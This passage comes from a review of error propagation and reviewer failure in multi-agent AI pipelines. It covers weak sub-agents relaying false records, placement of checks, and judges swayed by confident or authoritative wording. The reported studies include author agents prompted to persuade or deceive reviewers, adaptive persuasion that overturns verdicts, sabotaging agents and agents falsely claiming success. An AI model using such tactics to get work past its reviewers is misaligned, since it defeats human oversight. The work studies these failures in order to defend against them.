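| Claude Code, set B | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, set B | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The errors came from having a weaker sub-agent read the files for the strong model, not from delegation itself. Neither product made a mistake when the store contained no false records, and an equally strong sub-agent almost never passed on a false answer. In a simpler test program, three strong models were wrong in 553 of 900 trials when they relied on weaker sub-agents, compared with 11 of 540 when the sub-agent was the same model.

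Claude Code records what a sub-agent tells the main model, so the researchers could check whether the reports mentioned the warning signs. When Opus 5 read the set A files itself, it pointed out the false record's missing provenance in all 180 trials and accepted the claim only once. The weaker sub-agent's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 trials. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer after 54 of the 84 reports that left it out (64 percent) and after 21 of the 96 that included it (22 percent). Opus 5 was therefore partly at fault, since in those 21 trials it accepted the claim after reading that its provenance was doubtful.

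This is weaker evidence than the evidence from the three-agent chain, because nobody controlled which reports included the warning. A sub-agent that mentioned it may also have been more careful in other ways. In set B, only 55 reports mentioned the missing provenance. The error rate was 7 percent for those reports and 13 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Delegating may also take away a model's opportunity to check claims. Opus 5 used its tools over an average of 6.3 turns when it read the set A files itself, and 3.2 turns when it delegated. The effect didn't carry over to a code repository, where a single search is enough to check a claim. The researchers offer the lost opportunity to check as a hypothesis. To settle it, they would need to let the model delegate but require it to open one original record, and they didn't run that test.

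How a report arrived also affected whether models accepted it. They accepted an identically worded false report in 102 of 120 trials when it came back as a tool result, but in only 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a fellow agent. A sub-agent's summary is written by a language model, but it normally comes back as a tool result, just as the contents of a file do.

### Where reading the source doesn't help

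Wang and Mannby report that strong models reading the files directly made only two errors in 1,080 trials, but that total covers only the combinations of product and records in which the strong model was hard to fool. With other records, Codex gave the wrong answer in 172 of 180 trials in one case and 99 of 180 in another, even though its strong model had read the files itself. When the researchers removed both warning signs from one set, Opus 5 accepted the false record in 175 of 180 trials and GPT-5.6-sol in all 180. Delegation made no difference in that case because the files contained nothing for a careful reader to catch. A reviewer that opens an altered spreadsheet has the same problem if nothing in the file reveals the change.

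The researchers also had to keep the strong models from reading files themselves, as they might otherwise have done. They took away the main model's file-reading tools in Claude Code, but in Codex they could only instruct it to delegate. A model in ordinary use can open a file if a report seems odd, so the error rates in the table apply to systems that don't have that option or don't use it.

The paper describes the cheaper sub-agent as each product's default, but Claude Code no longer chooses a weaker reader by default. Anthropic's documentation page *Create custom subagents* states that since version 2.1.198 the built-in agent for searching files has inherited the main conversation's model "instead of always running on Haiku". Sub-agents that users define also inherit it unless the user picks another. A weak reader is therefore mostly a choice made to save money, and the documentation lists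 lower costs as a reason to use one.

Small differences in these results mean little, because two runs measuring the same fact disagreed 13.0 percent of the time. That variation could explain the gap between 20 and 22 errors, but the gap between 1 and 75 is much too large.

### Grounded and sceptical reviewers

A grounded reviewer receives or retrieves the original source and judges the output against it. Wang and Mannby compared this approach with telling the reviewer to be suspicious, which takes much less work. Without a reviewer, a system with real files and a weaker sub-agent gave the wrong answer in 15 of 40 trials. A grounded reviewer, which required the sub-agent to quote the original record, reduced this to 3, and a reviewer told only that the store might be unreliable reduced it to 1.

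The paper concludes that suspicion alone was enough. That is fair for this test, but 40 trials per version can't show that the two methods are equally good, since with 1 error against 3, either could be better. The grounded version was also fairly weak, because the sub-agent supplied the quotation. A row that the first agent copied from the sales spreadsheet would contain $4.2 million but might omit the heading "superseded". When the main model read the record itself, it made no errors in 40 trials.

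The suspicious reviewer might also reject honest reports, but the comparison doesn't measure how often, because its counts cover only trials with false records in the store. Access to the sources can reduce both wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals, since it gives the reviewer grounds for either decision.

A sceptical reviewer also needs enough information to correct errors. An aggregator in the three-agent chain could have refused to trust the worker, but it couldn't have found the correct answer without the passage. In a simulated version of the reviewer test, a reviewer that quoted the source eliminated errors in all three models that received its advice. A reviewer that only asserted the correct answer, which it must already have had, did about as well with two of the models and worse with GPT-4o-mini.

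### How an error changes on its way down a pipeline

Wang and Mannby's questions have short answers, which pass from one agent to the next unchanged. In a business report, each agent also uses the number it receives in its own work. Singh and Pawar (2026) traced wrong figures through this process in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. In one example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The next agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an increase of 8.3 percent, and a third writes that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" because of supply problems. The reviewer has no financial filings to consult, so it approves the analysis as well structured and soundly reasoned.

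The experiment ran 140 questions about company filings through four agents in a row, called Researcher, Analyst, Writer and Reviewer. After the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It moved most amounts up or down by 15 to 40 percent. After every stage, GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims in the text without any reference values, and a simple program compared the numbers in the text with known correct values. The table shows the percentage of the 346 errors that each method detected.

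| Text examined | GPT-4o, no reference values | Program with reference values | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's output | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst's output | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer's output | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer's output | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

Detection fell most when the Analyst turned raw figures into ratios and growth rates. A reader can compare "$71.2 billion" directly with a filing, but has to work backwards from "8.3 percent" to find the wrong number. In the last stage, the Reviewer was meant to check the report's consistency, and the errors were about as easy to find after its review as before.

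Some of the decline may occur because a writer who condenses a page of figures into a few hundred words leaves some of them out. A reviewer who sees only the report cannot detect an omitted wrong figure, but that figure also does less harm. In a later experiment with the same 346 errors and a pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where nobody checked anything, only 60.7 percent of the wrong figures were still in the final report. But conclusions drawn from a wrong figure can remain after the figure is gone, and counting the remaining figures misses those conclusions.

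GPT-4o's false rejection rate is unknown, because Singh and Pawar don't report how many correct figures it flagged.

A stronger model helped at the first stage, where Qwen3.5-397B detected 87.0 percent of the errors and Llama 3 70B detected 51.4 percent. In most cases, all four models compared by type of figure detected wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, and Qwen3.5 detected 98 percent of the wrong percentages. Adding 10 points to a profit margin often makes it absurd, while adding 13 percent to Boeing's costs produces a believable number that a reviewer can identify as wrong only by checking the filing.

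### When later agents keep the original request

Longer chains don't always make errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, each of which received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written. They scored each text from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that its claims matched a set of verified facts less well. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

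The experiment used general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, on which any of the models could correct a mistake from memory. A model in a business pipeline can't correct a company's unpublished sales figure that way. Having all the earlier text in view may also have helped, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Much of the apparent improvement may come from the change of model rather than from another review. Llama 3 70B's average score over the whole study was 0.272, exactly the third agent's average, which suggests that Llama was always the third agent. GPT-5.3, which had the worst average of the three models, appears to have always been the first. A separate measure of factual accuracy fell slightly along the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the last text wasn't clearly the most accurate.

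Developers who can't pass on all the earlier text can pass on references to it. Anthropic recommends that sub-agents save their work as files and send the lead agent short references, which limits what its engineers call the "game of telephone". In its research system, a separate agent also goes back to the documents to find the passages that support the claims in the finished report. In the sales example, the first agent would send the tab name and cell along with the figure, and a reviewer that followed the reference would find the heading "superseded". The reference would not help a reviewer that had no tool for opening the file.

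Singh and Pawar suggest a similar approach, in which figures and their citations stay in fixed fields that no agent rewrites as prose. They didn't test it, so whether it would work as well as adding checks is unknown.

### Checking at each handover

Singh and Pawar tested where to place checks by running their pipeline with no checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a check after each of the first three agents. The checker was a program that compared numbers with reference values, not a language model. Without checks, 60.7 percent of the wrong figures remained in the final report, compared with 58.4 percent with one check at the end and 16.2 percent with the earlier checks. The share of reports with no remaining errors was 20.0 percent with the check at the end and 68.6 percent with the earlier checks.

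This comparison overstates the advantage of early checks. The checks between agents attached a correction that the next agent could use. The final check could flag an error, but no agent came after it to correct the report, so it could do almost nothing to reduce the number of surviving errors. The fall from 58.4 to 16.2 percent therefore reflects the value of acting on a check as well as checking early. A real pipeline could also act on the final check, by returning the report to the author agent or holding it back.

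The three individual checks flagged 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent of the 346 errors. Singh and Pawar take this as a sign that nearly 90 percent of errors are beyond recovery by the third handover, and they multiply the shares that got past each check to estimate how many errors survive all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The observed figure was 16.2 percent. They attribute the difference to formatting changes, such as rounding, that the program couldn't match. But their other results suggest two further problems with the calculation.

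By the third check, only 24.6 percent of the wrong figures were still in the text, partly because of the earlier checks. The third check flagged 10.7 percent of all the errors, which is more than two fifths of those that remained. Late checks were less effective than early ones in this experiment, but much more effective than the "nearly 90 percent" figure suggests.

The checks also tended to find the same errors. If they had worked independently, the three together would have flagged about 89 percent, but they flagged 76.9 percent, only 1.5 points more than the first check alone. A number in a format that the program can't read will get past it at every handover.

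Repeating the check was useful for a different reason, because agents didn't always act on the corrections. The first check flagged 75.4 percent of the wrong figures, yet 70.2 percent were still in the Analyst's output. After the second check, the share fell to 24.6 percent in the Writer's output, compared with 65.9 percent in the pipeline without checks. In 87 of the 266 cases in which the checks intervened, the agent removed the wrong figure but left a gap instead of inserting the right one. Only one intervention was a false alarm, but the program had the right values to compare with, while a reviewer agent would first have to find them in the filings.

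The reports with checks at every handover scored 3.93 out of 5 for quality, against 4.44 for those with a final check. The evaluator judged internal consistency without seeing the correct figures, so it could score a fluent report with a false number above an accurate report with a gap. Noise probably also explains part of the difference, because the pipeline with no checks scored 4.16, and a final check that doesn't change the report has no obvious way of raising that to 4.44.

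### Where to put a limited number of checks

Checking every handover with a language model costs money and time. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, propose a way to choose which outputs to check when there is only enough money for some of them. Their method favours outputs that many later steps depend on and agents that have gone a long time without a check. It draws a map of which outputs feed into which others and gives each output u a weight:

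w(u) = rounds since the last check on its agent × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on u)

Each check covers everything since the previous check, including messages and tool results. The method adds up the unchecked weight that each output inherits from earlier ones, picks the check that would reduce the total most, and repeats until it has used up the budget.

For example, suppose each agent in a chain of four has gone one round without a check, so the first factor is always 1. The Researcher's output affects itself and three later outputs, so its weight is 4. In a simple chain, the benefit of a check is the unchecked weight accumulated so far multiplied by the number of outputs still to come.

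| Output to check | Weight | Accumulated weight | Outputs still to come | Benefit of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Analyst | 3 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Writer | 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Reviewer | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If only one output could be checked, the method would put the check on the Analyst's, whereas Singh and Pawar would check the Researcher's. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a checker at the Analyst's stage also reads the Researcher's output and can see the raw figure behind the growth rate. If that figure was wrong, the checker would only have to discard the Analyst's calculation. A checker that read only the Analyst's output would lose that advantage.

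The last output scores zero because the formula measures a check's value by how much it protects later agents and leaves out the benefit to the person who will read the report. The designers correct for this by always checking the final output and counting that check as part of the budget.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues made a fifth of the agents in each system sabotage the work. On 150 reasoning problems, accuracy was 92.0 percent without sabotage and 39.3 percent with it. Checking 40 percent of the outputs, chosen by the method, raised accuracy to 86.0 percent. The same number of checks placed at random raised it to 82.0 percent, and checking everything raised it to 89.3 percent but used about 38 percent more text in total. Most of the recovery therefore came from having checks at all, and choosing their placement added six correct answers out of 150. Placement mattered more on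 a task in which agents developed research ideas together, where the score was 0.902 out of 1 with chosen checks, 0.821 with random checks and 0.897 with everything checked.

The checkers in these tests were language models, and many of the problems were puzzles they could work through again, so the results are weaker evidence about claims that depend on an outside source.

More checks also brought more false alarms, each of which makes the agents redo sound work. In systems without sabotage, the checkers raised no false alarms when they checked 20 percent of the outputs. When they checked 40 percent, they wrongly objected in 4.67 percent of the reasoning problems and 6 percent of the research tasks. When they checked every output, those rates rose to 12 and 16 percent.

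## How the author's confidence and framing affect the verdict

A reviewer that can't open the sales spreadsheet can still use the author agent's wording to judge a claim. "Sales were $4.2 million, as the final accounts confirm" looks safer to approve than "sales seem to have been $4.2 million", although neither sentence comes with the accounts. Among people, certainty is some evidence of knowledge, because careful people hedge when they are unsure. Language models probably learn this cue from human writing. But certainty, like fluency, is weak evidence when the author is also a language model. Explanations and claims of expertise also make a statement look safer to approve when the reviewer has no better evidence.

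### Explanations and confident wording

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested fourteen judges on answers with and without a supporting explanation. Adding a plain, plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points on average. An explanation written to persuade lowered it by about the same amount, 12.5 points.

The content of the explanation mattered, not just the extra text. Judges accepted answers they had called "definitely incorrect" 36 to 39 percent of the time when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10 percent of the time when the explanation offered no support for the answer. Open-source judges were the most affected, with an average drop of about 20 points. Two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they came with an explanation, perhaps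 because an explanation gives a capable judge more places to find a mistake.

Confident wording can also sway a judge that has other evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two web-browsing agents that differed only in their instructions on how to write their reasoning and succeeded at nearly the same rate. The judges saw the agents' actions and screenshots as well as their reasoning, but they overestimated the success rate of the agent with the confident, manipulative style. GLM-4.1V overestimated it by 19.6 points and GPT-4o by 22.9, though both models are now old.

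An honest author agent can be at a disadvantage. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that had failed at a task, and found that judges consistently rated those that admitted it as more likely to have failed than those that claimed success. The judges were right to treat an admission as evidence of failure, but they also gave too much credit to claims of success. The study scored how well they could tell false claims of success from true ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one of its two benchmarks, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

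### Claims of authority

Labelling an answer as an expert's can change the verdict even when the answer itself stays the same. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o compared two answers labelled with their supposed origin. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between the answers shifted its verdicts by 18 percent, compared with 7 percent for "human" and "unknown". Its written justifications never mentioned the labels, so a developer reading them would not have learned that the labels had influenced the verdict. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested four levels of claimed expertise and found a bias that varied with the claimed level, even on tasks with objective answers.

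Newer models resist some of these effects. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* tested GPT-5.5 without the source passage. The model never abandoned a correct answer because a fellow agent contradicted it, but it did in 20 of 180 trials when an expert contradicted it.

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models and found that adding a citation, real or fabricated, consistently raised the rate of false or unsupported output. The prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference. The models were answering prompts, not reviewing another agent's work, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reviewers.

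Framing may change how strict a reviewer is without making it better at telling good work from bad. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), researchers had eight models look for security flaws in the same code with different surrounding text. Text that led a model to catch more of the flawed code also led it to raise more false alarms about sound code. A reassuring description therefore increases false approvals and reduces false rejections, and an alarming one does the reverse.

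### When a more capable author is more dangerous

The wording of a report matters most when another model acts on it. *The Capability Paradox* (Liu, Holz and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one model assesses a request and reports to a second, which decides whether to carry it out. The 42,000 trials used harmful requests that appeared legitimate, with 12 deciding models and 7 configurations of the reporting model. As the reporting model became more capable, the average share of harmful requests that got through rose from 18.4 to 63.9 percent. The highest rate was 94.4 percent.

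Liu and his co-authors attribute most of this rise to certainty. In their account, stronger models more often accepted the request as legitimate and said so assertively, which the deciding model treated as a reason to go ahead.

They tested the account with mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. Here the question is how much of the effect of capability passes through certainty of wording. The analysis first estimates how much more certain the reports become as capability rises (a). It then estimates how much a more certain report raises the chance of a harmful outcome when capability stays the same (b). In the simplest version of the method, the effect that passes through wording is a × b, and dividing it by the total effect gives the share:

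share explained by certainty = (a × b) / total effect

For example, if a stronger reporting model raised the approval rate by 40 points, and its firmer wording accounted for 30 of those points, the share due to wording would be 75 percent. In the larger of the study's two settings, which had 14 reporting models, the estimate was 74 percent, and the confidence intervals for the effect excluded zero. The smaller setting covered the full multi-agent system but had only six reporting models. Its result pointed in the same direction but was too weak to confirm the first, so the stronger evidence comes from the setting that is less like a complete pipeline.

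Mediation analysis can also attribute the effects of other traits to certainty. A capable model may write reports that are both more detailed and more assertive, and an analysis that measures only assertiveness will include the effect of the detail in its estimate. Rewriting the same reports in a hesitant tone would test the effect of certainty more directly.

Instructing the reporting models to be careful about safety didn't reliably help, but pairing reporting models that were competent in different fields cut the success rate of harmful requests from 52.8 to 2.0 percent, with little effect on harmless tasks. If one model endorses a harmful request, the other may not, in which case the deciding model no longer receives a unanimous, confident endorsement.

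The capable models in the study by Liu and colleagues failed differently from the weaker sub-agents that did the damage in the file-search tests in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Those sub-agents often missed or failed to report a warning sign, whereas the capable models understood what they read, found it convincing and vouched for it. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, describes a similar failure. Models started from a client's unverified account and used their legal knowledge to support it, which made the mistake more convincing than it would have been from a model with less legal knowledge.

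*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* also found, in a simulated comparison of 18 models, that those best at resisting a fellow agent's bare assertion tended to be the most easily misled by a forged document (rank correlation −0.76). GPT-5.6-sol never gave in to the assertion but accepted the document every time, while Llama 3.3 70B gave in to the assertion 13 percent of the time and accepted the document 5 percent of the time. Replacing a weak model with a strong one may therefore remove the vulnerability to bare assertions but worsen the vulnerability to forged documents.

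### When the author can reply

Some pipelines let the author agent respond to the reviewer's objections before the final verdict. Krishnan's blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Strange Loop Canon, 2026) describes an experiment on this arrangement. It used 150 cases involving purchasing decisions, exceptions to access rules, or disclosures about an AI model's weaknesses. In each case, the author agent had some evidence for its decision but not enough to meet the policy. The reviewer gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the author agent then replied and the reviewer gave a final verdict.

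In one case, the actor wanted to certify a model that had passed its overall performance threshold but did poorly for a group of small-business customers. The policy required the actor to disclose such a weakness or cover it with an approved remedy. The auditor noticed at first that the evidence didn't settle this point. The actor conceded the gap but argued that certification with a disclosure was reasonable and that later testing could deal with the rest. In about one case in eight, the auditor changed an unfavourable verdict to "compliant" or "compliant with caveats" in response to a reply like this, although the actor had supplied no new evidence.

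When the actor couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases, but with so few cases, a true rate of 12 percent would still produce that result about 4 percent of the time. Reminding the auditor not to accept confidence, urgency or polish in place of evidence cut the failures caused by replies from 12 to 4 percent. The remaining failures were all in the disclosure cases, where the policy left the most room for interpretation. They were especially common when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and aim its reply at the point in doubt.

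The auditors often recorded their doubts and approved anyway. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that assistants given misleading notices also often acted despite their doubts. Adding recognisable signs of a scam to 395 notices lowered the assistants' credibility ratings by about one point, but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Assistants that rated a rewritten notice 1 or 2 for credibility still carried out the harmful action 64.6 percent of the time.

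*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine frontier models by challenging their verdicts on subjects such as safety, toxicity and whether a text was written by AI. Each challenge argued for the opposite of the judge's verdict. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from the original after one challenge and after ten. A rating on a five-point scale counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

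| Challenge | Two-way verdict, after 1 | Two-way verdict, after 10 | Five-point rating, after 1 | Five-point rating, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Claimed expert | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Invented consensus of reviewers | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Another model adapting its arguments | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

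Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, 2 percent, but changed 44 percent of its verdicts under sustained pressure. The rates for scripted challenges are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, those rates were 5.3 to 12.7 percentage points lower, though the adaptive persuader was just as successful.

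Some of the changes were corrections, but 56 to 63 percent of changes under scripted challenges, and 70 percent with the adaptive persuader, moved away from the right answer. A judge that is right 60 percent of the time and changes its verdicts at random will also make 60 percent of its changes for the worse. So although the study describes pressure as corrupting on balance, these figures don't show that pressure overturns correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones. They do show that, in most of the tests, it didn't overturn wrong verdicts more readily, as a useful objection would.

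A reviewer may yield to an author's pressure even when it has a written policy. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had agents request approval for data-protection proposals, program code and research reports that all had grounds for rejection. Prompting the author agent to persuade the reviewer raised the approval rate by 19 percentage points, and prompting it to deceive raised the rate by 31. Part of the increase may come from extra chances to approve, because the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, while an author told to persuade or deceive could continue after a rejection.

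### Withholding the author's arguments

A developer can give the reviewer the task, the output and the sources but leave out the author's argument for approval. Some coding products already hide the agent's reasoning from the model that approves its actions. Leaving out the argument also removes one route for deliberate manipulation, since reviewed text can include content meant to influence the reviewer.

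Removing the author's arguments may work better than warning the reviewer about them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study called ALIBI, in which separating code from comments the reviewer couldn't verify was a better defence than telling the reviewer to distrust those comments. It also cites a test by Thornton, with only 100 samples, in which hostile comments had no significant effect on frontier models, so the strongest reviewers may gain less from the separation. General instructions about temperament seem to have little effect. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), prompting the judge of a debate between models to be more or less sycophantic (inclined to agree with others) barely changed its accuracy.

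Hiding the author's argument can deprive the reviewer of information it needs. In the telephone-lease question, for example, a reviewer that doesn't know the accounting rule might reject a correct answer if it never sees the author's explanation. *BASIL* (2025) makes a related point that a model that changes its answer in a sycophancy test may be responding sensibly to valid evidence in the prompt. Hiding the reasoning can also conceal misconduct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls monitoring a model's written reasoning the best instrument currently available for detecting deception or scheming. A separate monitor could read that reasoning without voting on the output.

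Developers can avoid part of this drawback by withholding the author's arguments from the reviewer but still providing the facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested people who approved or refused requests from AI agents. These reviewers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 39 with a chronological log, and 29 with a new display of the same facts as the log. Their approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 110 to 105 and then 103. Most of the improvement came from the information the log added, though language models may not use such information as people do.

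Krishnan proposes a rule for pipelines that let the author reply. If the reviewer objects that a requirement is unsupported, it may approve only after it receives new evidence for that requirement or withdraws the requirement and explains why. He concedes in Strange Loop Canon that this is very strict, because a new analysis of the same facts can be a good reason to change a verdict. For instance, if a reviewer misreads a correct proof, the author can offer a clearer explanation but no new evidence.

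## Errors that author and reviewer share

A reviewer agent that opens the sales spreadsheet and never sees the author's arguments can still make the same mistake independently. Suppose the company's financial year starts in April, so its third quarter runs from October to December, but the spreadsheet labels its columns only by month. An author agent that assumes calendar quarters will calculate third-quarter sales by adding up July, August and September. A reviewer built on the same model will probably make the same assumption, get the same total and approve it. A reviewer built on another developer's model may do so too, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

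### When both miss the same fault

Let pA be the probability that the author agent misses a possible fault and pB the probability that the reviewer misses it. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability pA·pB. If their misses are correlated, that figure is too low. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a paper on auditing AI agents, start from the standard formula for two correlated events:

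P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two agents' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the agents always miss the same faults. If each agent misses one fault in ten, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss the fault | Share of the author's faults that the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
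| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The right-hand column matters most in a pipeline, because the reviewer only sees faults that the author missed. At a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer that misses one fault in ten overall approves more than half of the faults that reach it.

A less accurate reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If it misses 20 percent of faults, but with a correlation of only 0.1, both agents miss 3.2 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for the more accurate reviewer in the table. It may also reject more good work, which the formula does not include. The formula also suggests testing a reviewer on errors that the author model really made, which are a harder and more relevant test than errors a developer plants by hand. The reviewer may catch nearly all the planted errors, because the author model would have caught them too.

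### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

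Multi-version programming relies on separately written programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they trusted.

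Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and the published test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one particular program from California failed on all the same inputs, where chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure.

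About half of the faults affected more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had caused them the most trouble.

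Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they tested only one small program and acknowledged that a system with more versions might still reach the reliability it needs. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

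### Wrong answers that models have in common

Language models have more in common than the students did, including training text, design and sometimes whole components. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar their mistakes are, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

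Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The study's comparisons between pairs of models are therefore more informative. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies with different designs.

This measure differs from ρ, which counts misses on the same item whether or not the answers match. A reviewer that would have given a different wrong answer may still reject the author's, and so stop an error without having the right answer itself, but one that would have given the same wrong answer will probably approve it. Kim and colleagues showed the effect of shared errors by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker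 than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which correctly answered some questions that it got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same tendency in judges of free-form answers. They needed a measure of similarity that accuracy doesn't inflate, since two unrelated models that are each 90 percent accurate will both be right on 81 percent of questions. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa but counts agreement differently.

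Observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that assign similar probabilities count as similar even if their top choices differ. Expected agreement is the level that unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. A score of 0 means that the two models agree no more than unrelated models would.

Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without reference answers. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher the judge marked it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because capable models resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent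 of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. The models in both studies are now old, and better models make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to share. If author and reviewer each miss 5 percent of faults with a correlation of 0.7, both miss 3.6 percent, which is lower than 5.5 percent. But the reviewer then approves 72 percent of the faults the author missed, so it adds less to the author's work than before.

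### Whether judges favor their own work

Besides sharing errors with the author, a judge may prefer text like its own. This preference is hard to measure because a judge that ranks its own answer first may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge favors its own wrong answer with how often it favors a similarly wrong answer from a model of about the same ability. If the rates match, the judge is choosing wrong answers because the question is hard, not because the answers are its own.

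Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared how different judges rated the same author's answers. Judges from four families of open models compared answers from all four families in 9,312 trials, and no judge saw its own output. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7 percent of the available support, close to an even split, but the other three judges gave the same answers only 42.1 percent. Yi's judge therefore favored them by 7.6 points. Across the families, this advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7.

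Familiarity may explain some of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word fragment, as text from other families. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61 percent. They warn that this doesn't mean familiarity causes 61 percent of the effect, since good text may also be predictable. The judges were also inconsistent, picking a different winner in 55.4 percent of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed.

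Results for newer models conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8 percent, so hiding the names offers little protection. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no consistent pattern across ten judges. GPT-5.5 gave its own work an average of 5.78 and other models' work 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and others' 4.35. Once the study controlled for other differences, the apparent self-preference disappeared.

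Most of these studies compare or rank answers, so their figures don't translate directly into rates of false approval. In Tanveer's olympiad pilot, the author model reviewed its own wrong answers more strictly than a model from another family did. Same-model reviewers can also catch deliberate sabotage, because a fault inserted on purpose need not come from a blind spot that author and reviewer share. Developers have more reason to worry that a same-model reviewer shares the author's errors than that it favors its own work.

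### How many votes a panel is worth

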